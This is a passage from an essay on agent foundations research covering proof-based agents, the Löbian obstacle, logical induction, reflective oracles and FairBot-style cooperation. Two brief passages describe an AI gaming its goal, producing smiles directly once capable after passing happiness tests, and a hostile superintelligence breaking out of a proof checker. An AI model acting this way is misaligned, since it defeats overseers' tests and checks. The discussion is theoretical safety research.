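In another exchange, a reader asked Ngo to imagine two groups of early astronomers. One believes that planets must follow a simple mathematical rule and guesses that they move in circles, while the other believes that nature is too complicated for simple rules. The reader argued that although the circles are wrong, the people who eventually find the answer will be successors of the first group, because the second has no way to make progress. Ngo replied that planets are easy to formalise and impossible to experiment on. On questions such as what makes people happy or what makes a new company succeed, the second group could make progress by trying things, while the first might spend a long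 time writing elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications.

In a 2025 discussion under an essay by Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, Ngo wrote that he now endorsed something very close to the view he had criticised, and that researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. His reversal removes the best-known opponent of a clean theory, but it gives proof-based agents only limited support, because someone can believe that a compact theory of agency exists and still think that a program that searches for proofs is a poor first guess at it. Astronomers who expected planets to follow a simple rule were similarly right, even though the planets do not move in circles.

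The disagreement is also hard to settle because the participants don't agree on what it is about. Demski didn't think his support for MIRI's research depended on realism about rationality. Ngo's 2018 examples of this realism ranged from the claim that there is an ideal decision theory to the claim that contradictory preferences are a serious fault, and a person could accept some of them and reject others.

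### Nobody can test it on existing systems

Kepler replaced circles with ellipses to fit years of measurements. Critics say agent foundations has no comparable data. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) defended working without it. He wrote that he spends his time reading mathematics, pacing and trying to prove theorems, and that it was hard even to think how experiments would be relevant. To him, being asked about experiments felt like being asked why he hadn't soldered a prototype.

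He had several reasons. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and he thinks they would be deadly by default, so building one to learn from it wouldn't be worth the danger. He doesn't think existing AI models display the phenomenon. He also thinks AI reverses the usual order of science, in which people observe something and look for the law behind it. We already have the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and we need to work out what they lead to. He compared his work to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing developed in 1936 without running experiments and which applies to any computer regardless of its parts.

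The longest reply, from an anonymous commenter, argued that experiments are needed to find out whether self-consistent mathematics describes anything real. For every simplified model that captures a complicated system, vastly more look similar and fail. Powerful agents may not exist yet, but humans do, and so do AI models that are somewhat agentic and cheap to query. The commenter asked why anyone should expect a theory of agency that applies to neither to be reliable about the first dangerous system. The commenter also cited MIRI's own expectations, quoting Soares's prediction that the first minds people build will be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. If so, a theory that doesn't apply to messy minds would leave out the ones that matter most.

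Nate Showell, another commenter on *Agent foundations*, compared the field to string theory in physics. String theorists study energies that no experiment can reach, and Showell said that agent foundations researchers study idealised superintelligent systems that nobody can observe. In both cases, he argued, the choice of subject keeps the theory from being tested, and researchers use what they can observe mainly as targets to fit their models to.

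Altair answered that he was trying to understand agency in general and did want a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. He had worked for a little over three years without finding one, and would not be surprised to need a few more years. Meanwhile, he constantly worried whether his assumptions matched reality. By "experiments" he had meant things like training a small neural network, and he had not meant to dismiss all contact with the world.

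A commenter called aysja used history to defend thinking first, listing ideas that began with philosophical or mathematical reasoning, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, several of Galileo's concepts and Turing's machines. The anonymous critic replied that scientists then tested the physical ideas on this list against observation, corrected them and discarded their failed rivals. Turing is an awkward example for both sides. Altair had written that Turing wanted to understand computation to build better computers, but commenters pointed out that he was solving a problem in pure mathematics. His theory became useful anyway, which shows that useful work doesn't require a practical aim, though one example can't show how often this happens.

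Only Cole Wyeth, another participant, offered Showell a prediction. He had predicted that large language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at a task based on the universal distribution, the weighting of programs by simplicity that AIXI uses. He said that they apparently do. He called the evidence loose, but it is the kind of link between theory and real systems that Showell had asked for. However, it supports the idea that language models learn in a way that resembles AIXI's, rather than anything about agents that act on proofs.

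Altair's best excuse is that his theory is unfinished, but that excuse isn't available for proof-based agents. By 2025 they had been around for fifteen years, and the main results about them are complete theorems. Each is a definite claim about any program that satisfies its conditions, and one could write such a program and watch it run. But nobody in the exchange supplied a way to tell whether a trained network satisfies the conditions, or comes close enough for the conclusion to hold approximately. Without that, observing a network cannot count for or against the theorems.

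As another commenter noted, string theory at least has to agree with everything physicists have already observed, even where it predicts nothing new that they can check. We have no comparable list of facts about humans and trained networks that a theory of proof-based agents has to reproduce.

### Tractable problems and important ones

LaVictoire compared the study of proof-based agents to looking under a streetlight. A critic can object that researchers end up working on the problems they can state precisely, and may never get to the ones that matter.

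This came up in October 2013, when five people met to argue about MIRI's strategy. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, represented MIRI. The other three were Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to MIRI's (2014) transcript, Steinhardt did not agree that AI researchers recognise reflection as an important problem. He also wasn't sure that mathematicians, whom MIRI was recruiting, had the best skills for the work.

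One of MIRI's main topics at the time was the Löbian obstacle, which is that a proof-based agent cannot prove that everything an equally strong successor proves is true. Steinhardt had assumed MIRI thought this had to be solved to reach safe AI. Yudkowsky said it was "not a big obstacle to AI" and that a future theory might use an approach in which it never arises. MIRI worked on it because it was defined precisely enough for other people to work on.

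Steinhardt was much more excited about another problem, which he had heard from Christiano. Suppose an AI with unlimited computing power is meant to pursue somebody's goals but doesn't know what they are. How could it acquire them? This problem is as idealised as anything MIRI studied, and Steinhardt accepted the assumption of unlimited computing power here, but he thought the question mattered more. Yudkowsky replied that he could list other things nobody knew how to do with infinite computing power, but none as crisp as the Löbian obstacle.

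Yudkowsky answered the streetlight objection by arguing that a field needs crisp problems to get started and that such problems are scarce. He had found it extremely difficult to isolate any part of the subject that a newcomer could work on, so he considered this part valuable even if it proved irrelevant in itself. He expected work on it to teach people something about how a system can reason about itself, but admitted that it might teach them nothing, which he called "kind of sad but still plausible".

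Yudkowsky was more explicit three years later, in an email that Soares attached to his comments on the reviews. He wrote that a technique usable in a safe AI will probably have a very simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long. He expected the complicated parts of MIRI's results not to carry over to real systems, and he saw difficult proofs as a sign that the researchers were still confused.

This lowers the standard the work has to meet, but it also makes failure hard to detect. If the theorems aren't supposed to carry over and the topic isn't supposed to be important, the only remaining test is whether the people who worked on it went on to understand something else better.

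Soares had another reason for choosing these problems. One of the Open Philanthropy Project's advisers had given an example of research they would prefer. Q-learning, a common method in reinforcement learning, picks the action with the highest estimated value. If two actions are both worth 10 but the noisy estimates are 9 and 12, the method uses 12, so it systematically overestimates the value of its choice. A newer version, double Q-learning, corrects this by using one set of estimates to choose the action and a separate set to value it. The adviser liked this work because it fixes a known fault in a system that people use.

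Soares agreed that research of this kind was worthwhile. But machine learning researchers were already well placed to do it, so he expected MIRI to contribute more by studying questions that didn't fit established methods. On this account, MIRI chose questions that other people were neglecting, whether or not they were easy to study. That is a reasonable way for a small institute to choose its topics, but it gives an outsider no reason to think the topics bear on real agents.

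Karnofsky's objection in 2013 was about timing. He agreed that the deep problems would need solving, but thought that people would have far better tools once they could experiment on more advanced AI, and that pure theory was the wrong way to study the problems. Yudkowsky distrusted plans that put off the basic problem, because he expected people to patch over it without knowing what they were approximating. The experiments Karnofsky wanted have since become partly possible, because anyone can cheaply question AI models, so the complaint about experiments was stronger in 2025 than it could have been in 2013.

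### Was the model ever meant as a blueprint?

All four complaints would be more damaging if MIRI had planned to build proof-based agents. MIRI later denied this, but the 2013 conversation shows a more ambitious hope.

Yudkowsky said then that the developers of a safe AI would need extreme concern for safety from the start. He knew of no technique for making a powerful system safe if it was built from arbitrary parts. Muehlhauser compared the task to writing autopilot software, where engineers choose a different architecture from the outset because they need guarantees about behaviour. He thought the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning", and that this was very different from what someone would build with safety in mind.

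Steinhardt and Amodei suspected that the guarantees had to be formal proofs. Steinhardt wanted to allow statistical ones, which come from testing. Yudkowsky said he trusted a statistical guarantee for exactly what it covered. If someone draws a thousand items from a well-mixed barrel without finding a fault, the next item is very likely to be fine. But once an AI becomes much more intelligent, its behavior is no longer drawn from the same barrel. He imagined an AI that passes ten thousand tests in which it makes people smile by making them happy, then becomes able to produce smiles directly and stops making people happy. Steinhardt thought a system with such brittle goals would have failed long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would have been achieving its goal all along, and its programmers would have misunderstood what the goal was.

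Yudkowsky wanted something stronger than tests for an AI that modifies itself. If each rewrite carries an independent 1% chance of a mistake that corrupts the AI's goals, the chance that they survive 100 rewrites intact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. He hoped for a system that reasons about the world with probabilities but has, at the core of its self-modification, a process that always works because it is like theorem proving. He doubted that the simplest versions of this were achievable, and thought that one might instead prove a weaker property, such as that errors don't accumulate with each rewrite.

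Even this plan differed from A() in what its theorems would be about. Yudkowsky told the group that logic is a bad fit for the outside world, which is uncertain and doesn't have a logical structure. Transistors do have one, he said, and engineers increasingly prove that chips are correct where they once relied on testing. He wanted theorems about the AI's reasoning process rather than its surroundings. A() proves theorems about the world program and picks its action directly from them.

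The statements from 2016 are more modest. Soares said that practical AI would almost certainly not be logic-based, and he told a reviewer that MIRI wasn't imagining "a scenario where we literally have arithmetical agents that we want to run". The researchers had noticed that their best models of abstract reasoning couldn't handle self-reference, and they were studying that failure to learn about the underlying problem. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair likewise says that he isn't aiming for provably safe AI and that he uses proofs to understand how systems behave.

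Yudkowsky had already made the main disclaimers in 2013, so it would be unfair to call them a retreat from a failed blueprint. But in 2013 MIRI's side could imagine a real AI with a proof-like component at its centre, to which results about proof-based agents would have applied fairly directly. That hope seems to have faded. The machine learning kluge that Muehlhauser expected to be the fastest route has no such component unless somebody adds one. The model doesn't resemble any part of a system like that, so it is relevant only if it helps people understand something.

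### Proving theorems and deciding by proof

Some AI models in 2026 write mathematical proofs in formal languages, and a separate program checks every line. These models are not counterexamples to the critics' objection, because they are trained neural networks, and being able to prove theorems is different from making decisions by proof.

A() decides by searching for proofs, and without the search it could only return its default answer. A trained network writes a proof one symbol at a time, using numerical weights set by training. It can guess at a useful intermediate step, fail and try something else. It doesn't need a proof that attempting the theorem is its best available action, just as a mathematician can act without first proving that the action is best. The Open Philanthropy Project's adviser predicted something similar, a heuristic reasoner that uses logic when logic is useful.

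The difference affects what Löb's theorem implies. If PA is consistent, a network that writes proofs in PA will never produce a valid proof of PA's consistency, however capable it becomes, and neither will anyone else working in PA. But the network can still act on the assumption that PA is consistent, as mathematicians do, whereas A() can act only on what it has proved.

Proofs *about* an agent are a separate case. A researcher can prove that a simple learning program settles on the best action even if the program has no concept of proof. Altair uses proofs in this way, as a method of understanding. Such a theorem doesn't make the program a proof-based agent, and Löb's theorem places no special limit on how the program chooses.

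A system can be partly proof-based. Suppose engineers let a trained network propose changes to its own code, but a checker installs a change only if it comes with a valid proof that the new code is safe. Results about proof-based agents could apply to the checker, even though the network finds its proofs by heuristics. Yudkowsky described a similar division of labour in 2013, saying he wouldn't care what had produced a proof as long as it wasn't a hostile superintelligence that could break out and destroy the rest of the system. The checker would run into the Löbian obstacle if a proposed change replaced the checker itself, because it would need a proof that whatever its replacement accepts is safe.

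## The case for keeping the questions and replacing the theorem prover

Defenders and critics of proof-based agents agreed that real agents will reason by heuristics, and at least some critics granted that the theory of how a system can reason about itself had a gap. One could therefore accept that the questions are real but argue that researchers should study them with a better reasoner than A().

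By 2016 Soares was close to this view. He told the Open Philanthropy Project's reviewers that MIRI was developing probabilistic methods that avoid the standard paradoxes of self-reference, and that a forthcoming paper on "logical induction" reported some success.

### Why ordinary probability is not enough

A person has to look at a coin to learn how it landed, but can work out the 87,653rd digit of π without observing anything new. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, call the first kind of uncertainty empirical and the second logical.

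Probability theory works well for the coin but not for the digit. It assigns probability 1 to anything that follows from what the reasoner knows, which includes the digit as well as the output of A's source code. This follows from the rule that if P implies Q, then Q is at least as probable as P. Suppose the digit is a 7. PA can prove this by calculation, so PA also proves "if 1 + 1 = 2, then the digit is a 7", and a reasoner that follows the rule must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A set of probabilities that respects every such implication is called coherent, and a reasoner whose probabilities are coherent cannot represent logical uncertainty.

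The usual argument for obeying the rules of probability is that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks them a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can do the same to anyone who hasn't. A reasoner would have to know all of mathematics to ensure that no bookmaker could ever win this way.

One of the reviewers objected that probabilities over sentences don't have to be coherent. Soares agreed that one can name one variable "φ" and another "not φ" and give them unrelated probabilities, but said the names would then be only labels, and the probabilities wouldn't help in reasoning about logic. The difficulty is therefore deciding how much coherence to give up. Some earlier proposals enforced the rule about implications only after someone had proved the implication, so they didn't tell the reasoner what to believe before there was a proof, which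 is when it needs the help.

MIRI had two partial answers. One method respected logical relationships. For instance, if two claims were known to be mutually exclusive, it gave them probabilities that added up to at most 1. Another method learned from frequencies, so after seeing many digits of π, it would consider a distant digit equally likely to be a 5 or a 3. Soares thought neither method was very interesting alone. Surprisingly, the simple ways of achieving the two goals conflicted, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

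### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Every sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 75% on some day, anyone may buy or sell shares in it that day for 75 cents.

A slow theorem prover works alongside the market. By day n, for example, it might have found every PA theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The traders are computer programs that place orders each day after seeing the prices. They must be efficient, meaning that the time they take to choose orders on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

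Many shares never pay out, because PA neither proves nor refutes the sentence, so we need some way to value what a trader holds. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything the prover has proved so far. Each such labelling, or plausible world, gives the trader's holdings a value. The definition is then:

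> A market is a **logical inductor** if no efficient trader can make its plausible gains grow without limit while its plausible losses stay bounded.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the prover takes 100 days to prove it. A trader buys one share a day. Its losses can never exceed $50, because from day 100 every share is worth $1 in every plausible world. It gains 50 cents every day after that, without limit, so this market is not a logical inductor. A market that kept the price at 99 cents would fail too, though the trader would gain more slowly. In a logical inductor, the price of every theorem must approach $1.

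A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once the prover proves "φ or ψ", at least one of φ and ψ is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

This is why the market prices truth rather than provability. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a simpler market whose shares pay only when someone proves the sentence. There, if PA can settle neither φ nor "not φ", neither share ever pays and both should cost nothing. In a logical inductor, exactly one of the two is true in each plausible world, so the pair is always worth $1 and their prices must converge to a total of $1. The price of an undecidable sentence also settles strictly between 0 and 1. If it sank towards zero,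 a trader could buy one share for 50 cents, another for 25, another for 12.5 and so on, never spending more than $1 in total, and in some plausible world all of those shares would be worth $1 each.

### What the market believes about a distant digit of π

In this example, each day is assigned a claim that a particular digit of π is a 7. The claims are easy to write down, but the digits lie so far out, and their distance grows so fast, that the prover settles each claim only long after its day. We assume that nobody has an efficient way to guess these digits and that a tenth of them are 7s.

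Suppose the market prices each new claim at 30 cents. A trader can sell one share, wait for the prover to settle the claim, then sell another. Each sale brings in 30 cents and costs the trader $1 about one time in ten, so the trader makes 20 cents on average. After 1,000 settled claims it has made about $200, and its gains keep growing. The trader waits because selling a share every day would leave it with more and more unsettled bets, and in some plausible world it would lose them all.

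If the market instead priced each claim at 5 cents, a trader could make about 5 cents a share on average by buying rather than selling. Traders can exploit the market unless the price approaches 10 cents. When the prover calculates a particular digit, the price of a claim about that digit moves to $0 or $1.

The 10% depends on the assumption that the digits are hard to predict. If some quick calculation picked out places where 7s were more common, a trader could use it, and the market's prices would have to come to reflect the pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define the digits as unpredictable if, whenever an efficient method selects infinitely many of the claims, the frequency of 7s among them tends to a tenth, even if the method looks at the market's prices.

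A logical inductor can also become confident of facts well before the prover proves them. Suppose a very slow program always returns 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this for all inputs at once. PA can still prove it for any single input, with a proof that traces the program's full run. A logical inductor comes to assign the claim for input n a probability near 1 by day n, even if that run would finish long afterwards. It also learns to give the three possible answers probabilities that add up to about 1 before it can tell which answer is right.

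A() treats the same claims differently. If its proof search stops before finding a proof about the program's output, A() has no basis for choosing an action, however regular the earlier outputs were.

### How to build a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can produce such prices. Their algorithm combines all the efficient traders into a single firm, then sets prices so that the firm can win almost nothing.

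1. **List the traders.** The algorithm goes through every pair of a program and a time limit, and cuts the program off when its time runs out. Every efficient trader appears somewhere in this list.
2. **Give them budgets.** It makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget and scales down the copy's orders so that it cannot lose more than its budget in any plausible world.
3. **Form the firm.** It adds up all the copies' orders, after multiplying those of trader k with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Trader 3 with a budget of $2, for instance, counts for 1/32. Trader k joins the firm on day k.
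4. **Set the prices.** It searches for prices at which the firm's orders on day n cannot gain more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

The firm can therefore never gain more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If some efficient trader could exploit the market, its losses would be bounded, so one of its copies would have a large enough budget to trade exactly as it does. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains, while the firm's other members could lose at most $2 in total. The firm's gains would be unlimited too, which contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

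Step 4 works only if suitable prices exist, and self-reference can prevent this. Suppose a sentence χ is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. At 49 cents χ is true and worth buying, while at 50 cents it is false and worth selling. If a trader switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there is no price at which it stops trading.

Garrabrant and colleagues prevent this by requiring every trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. If a trader buys at one price and sells at another, there must then be a price in between at which it does neither. A theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer extends the argument to many sentences at once, guaranteeing that there are prices at which the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it cannot profit. The algorithm finds a close enough approximation by trying one set of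 prices after another.

Continuity means that traders can read prices only to finite precision. The program D() from the earlier diagonalisation argument consults a prediction about itself and does the opposite. It became predictable for the same reason, once it could read the prediction only with a small error. Logical induction turns that observation into a theorem about a whole system of beliefs. Soares was therefore right that diagonalisation threatens reasoners of every kind, but a probabilistic reasoner can escape it, as the reviewers said.

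Many desirable properties follow from the simple definition of a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that various writers had wanted from a reasoner with limited time. They designed their algorithm to have only two of them, that a computer can run it and that efficient traders cannot exploit it, and proved that ten others follow. One of the ten is a form of trust in its own future beliefs, which bears on whether an agent can trust its successors. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) also lists this property among the main results.

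### Reflective oracles

A logical inductor supplies beliefs but doesn't choose actions. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) instead starts with agents that choose among actions in a world containing other agents as powerful as they are.

Their example is Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each can read the other's code. If the first player is going to choose heads, the second predicts this and chooses tails. But the first predicts that and chooses tails instead, so they cannot both predict each other perfectly. In practice, each program would run the other's code, which would run its own code again, without end.

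A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that the programs can consult instead of a theorem prover. Each question consists of a program M, which may itself consult the oracle, and a probability p. The oracle answers 1 if M returns 1 with probability above p, and 0 if that probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Letting the oracle answer at random removes the paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will return 1 with probability above one half, then returns the opposite. If the oracle answered 1 more than half the time, the program would return 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always have answered 0. Answering 0 more than half the time would fail in the same way. So the oracle must answer 1 exactly half the time. The program then also returns 1 exactly half the time, which is the case where the oracle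 is allowed to answer at random.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let u(0) and u(1) be the values of their outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program that returns 1 with probability

> (u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this exceeds one half, which is true exactly when action 1 is better. Say action 0 pays $20, which the agent values at 1, and action 1 pays $15, which it values at 0.75. The probability is 0.375, so the oracle answers 0, and the agent takes action 0.

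In Matching Pennies, the values depend on what the other player does, and that player consults the same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Here, each player chooses heads half the time, using randomness from the oracle.

These agents never search for proofs, and they treat other players as an ordinary part of the world. But each agent is given a program that computes what would happen after each of its possible actions. A() had to work this out from the world's source code, which was much of the reason for studying A(). The new agents solve the problem of predicting their equals by assuming an answer to Slepnev's question about how the world depends on the agent's choice.

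### AIXI inside its world

Researchers have since used reflective oracles to rebuild AIXI, whose original hypotheses could not contain AIXI itself. In the new version, the agent and its hypotheses have access to the same reflective oracle, so the agent is no more powerful than the worlds it considers, and some of those worlds can contain it.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, and Cole Wyeth call this version, reflective AIXI, "an excellent (and perhaps underappreciated) approach to embeddedness". Their main reason is that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). This means that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converges on such an oracle's behaviour, so we can stop it at any time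 and take its latest guess. Limit-computability doesn't require the program to indicate how close that guess is.

In game theory, a player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give some positive probability to the way the other players really behave. Without one, a player may never learn how the others behave. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that players who meet this condition eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, even though they start by simply learning about one another. For example, a player who notices that an opponent in rock, paper, scissors usually chooses rock will respond with paper rather than randomise. However, the players must all share one reflective oracle, and the paper's conclusion acknowledges that this critical assumption is hard to justify.

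*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) proves a similar result for embedded AIXI agents, whose hypotheses are whole universes that contain such agents. It also describes a version that plans only a limited number of steps ahead and tolerates small errors. Over time, this version plans further ahead and its errors shrink, so it approximates the ideal agent increasingly well.

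These results weaken one of the defenders' reasons for studying proof-based agents, which was that AIXI could not represent itself. A researcher who wants an agent that can reason about itself and its equals can now use reflective AIXI instead of a theorem prover. But Wyeth and Hutter say reflective AIXI has a serious limitation. It is still computationally unbounded, so it isn't clear how it would treat the prospect of improving itself.

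### Results that hold only in the limit

Logical inductors have one advantage over reflective AIXI in that an ordinary computer could run them. They would be hopelessly slow, though, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also has no way to direct its computation towards the questions that matter for a decision.

The larger problem is that nearly all the theorems about logical inductors concern what happens eventually. We can ruin a logical inductor's beliefs on the 23rd day, for instance by setting every probability to zero, and it still satisfies the definition. The same is true if we ruin its beliefs on any finite number of days, including all the days on which anyone would use it.

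We also cannot calculate how long to wait for the price of a provable sentence to approach $1. Suppose a program could give, for any sentence, a day after which the price must stay above 99 cents if the sentence is provable, and could do the same for every threshold closer to $1. We could then search for a proof of the sentence and, at the same time, for a day on which its price was too low for the sentence to be provable. One of these searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. We would then have a mechanical test for provability, and no such test exists for systems like PA.

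One of the Open Philanthropy Project's advisers had already criticized an earlier MIRI paper for this kind of guarantee. The paper was about "inductive coherence", a weaker property that every logical inductor also has. The adviser thought the thing to worry about was whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, not what happens in the limit. A system that misses some pattern could be safe if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% probability turn out to be true. But a system could have the guarantee and still be dangerous on a limited computing budget, because it may assign certainty to something it hasn't proved as long as more computing would correct the mistake.

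Logical inductors have a calibration guarantee, but it too concerns the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more claims. For each group, one unpredictable digit of π determines whether all the claims are true or all are false, so a sensible reasoner gives each claim 50%. After four groups, the last one contains 1,000 of the 1,111 claims, so at least 90% of the claims so far have been true or at least 90% have been false. The reasoner looks badly calibrated, and will again after the next group, even though it has made no mistake.

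Soares answered that he was "completely on board" with the warning against perfectionism. He saw the work as using simple mathematical models to fill basic gaps in our understanding of good reasoning. He guessed that the real disagreement was about whether dedicated research could change how people build AI, perhaps as much as the move from expert systems to deep learning had, and whether such a change was necessary. When another reviewer complained that the running time would grow far too quickly, he replied that the existing theories of ideal induction couldn't run at all, so even a doubly exponential running time was progress.

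This defends the choice of subject but doesn't answer the adviser's complaint. A theorem about the limit can show that something is possible, but not that a particular system is behaving well today. Before 2016, one could reasonably have suspected that the paradoxes of self-reference prevented any computable reasoner from holding sensible beliefs about its own beliefs. Logical induction refutes that suspicion, even though its algorithm is slow. Assurance about a real system requires bounds that apply after a known amount of computing.

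### Which objections the replacement answers

The original objection was that real agents reason differently, have less computing power and have bodies. The replacement, a logical inductor, makes the most progress on the first difference. It learns from experience which strategies to rely on, assigns degrees of belief and revises them. Garrabrant and colleagues note that it resembles practical machine learning methods that pool the predictions of many models. It still contains a theorem prover, but the prover only settles bets, and the beliefs come from traders that can use any efficient rule of thumb. This is fairly close to the heuristic reasoner that the Open Philanthropy Project's adviser expected.

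A trained neural network is still not a logical inductor. Suppose a network with fixed weights always assigns 95% probability to some provable sentence. A trader who buys a $1 share in that sentence every day at that price gains 5 cents a day forever once the sentence is proved. The network could be an excellent reasoner by any ordinary standard and still fail the definition, which requires beliefs that keep improving indefinitely. To apply a result about logical inductors to networks, we would need to know how far a system can fall short of the definition and still keep the property we care about.

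There has been less progress on modeling limited computing power. Logical induction at least accounts for limited time, since on any given day the reasoner has finished only a finite amount of work and must believe something about the rest. But it needs far more time than any real machine has, and reflective oracles assume even more computing power.

This work has barely addressed the agent's hardware. A logical inductor is a list of prices with no location in the world whose mathematics the prices are about. Agents that consult reflective oracles do appear inside their worlds, as A() does, but they are programs that always run correctly, and nothing that happens in those worlds can affect the oracle.

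## Does cooperation based on proofs survive limited computing power?

The best-known positive result about proof-based agents is that two programs can read each other's code, each prove that the other will cooperate, and so cooperate in a game where they would normally betray each other. This result is a good candidate for the robustness test because researchers have already replaced its unlimited proof search with a limited one and its proofs with simulation, and have begun to replace its exact reasoning with the judgement of language models.

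### The Prisoner's Dilemma with open source code

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. A player's points depend on both choices:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 |

Each player starts with 1 point, gains 2 if the other cooperates, and loses 1 by cooperating. Defecting therefore earns one point more whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

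In an open-source game, the players submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns "cooperate" or "defect". A player who switches to a different program may get a different response, so defecting can leave that player worse off. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a Nash equilibrium between submitted programs a program equilibrium. As *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) recounts, Tennenholtz proposed that both players submit a program that cooperates if the opponent is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. Each player then gets 2 points. If one player submits anything else, the opponent's program defects and that player gets at most 1.

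This program is now usually called CliqueBot, and it is fragile. If two people write it with different variable names, their programs defect against each other.

Few real agents can read each other completely, but LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) noted in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that real agents normally have some information about one another from outside the game. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) give the example of a company that can read another company's bylaws in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*.

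### FairBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, wanted a program that could work out for itself whom to cooperate with. They called their simplest one FairBot. Here C means cooperate and D means defect:

```
def FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

As long as PA proves only truths, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that really do cooperate with it.

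When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Slepnev was the first to show that they cooperate. Suppose two people have written FairBot differently. Let A be the sentence "the first program cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

1. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
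2. A proof of "A and B" can be turned into a proof of A and a proof of B, so PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. From lines 1 and 2, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed, and each player gets 2 points.

The same argument doesn't establish mutual defection, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but defects by default. To prove that FairBot defects, PA would have to prove that some sentence has no proof. This would amount to proving its own consistency, since an inconsistent system proves every sentence. A post announcing the paper, also titled *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, similarly explains that the formal system cannot prove that it won't derive a contradiction.

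The argument does not require the programs to look alike. Two FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, even if they search for proofs in formal systems that contradict each other. For example, one can use PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. They cooperate because both systems contain PA, where the four lines above are valid.

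### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 points when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues considered this a fault. They imagined a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could be described as "cooperating", since it hasn't mutated into something that would put the person in hospital, but nobody thinks the person should spread it in return. The virus doesn't respond to what people do, so the person loses nothing by defecting, which here means staying home.

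PrudentBot therefore also tests how its opponent treats DefectBot, a program that always defects:

```
def PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = C" and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove that an opponent such as FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates. FairBot's defection therefore follows from the consistency of PA, which PA+1 assumes and PA cannot prove. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would defect against FairBot and against copies of itself.

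In the table of outcomes, each cell gives the row program's points and then the column program's.

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
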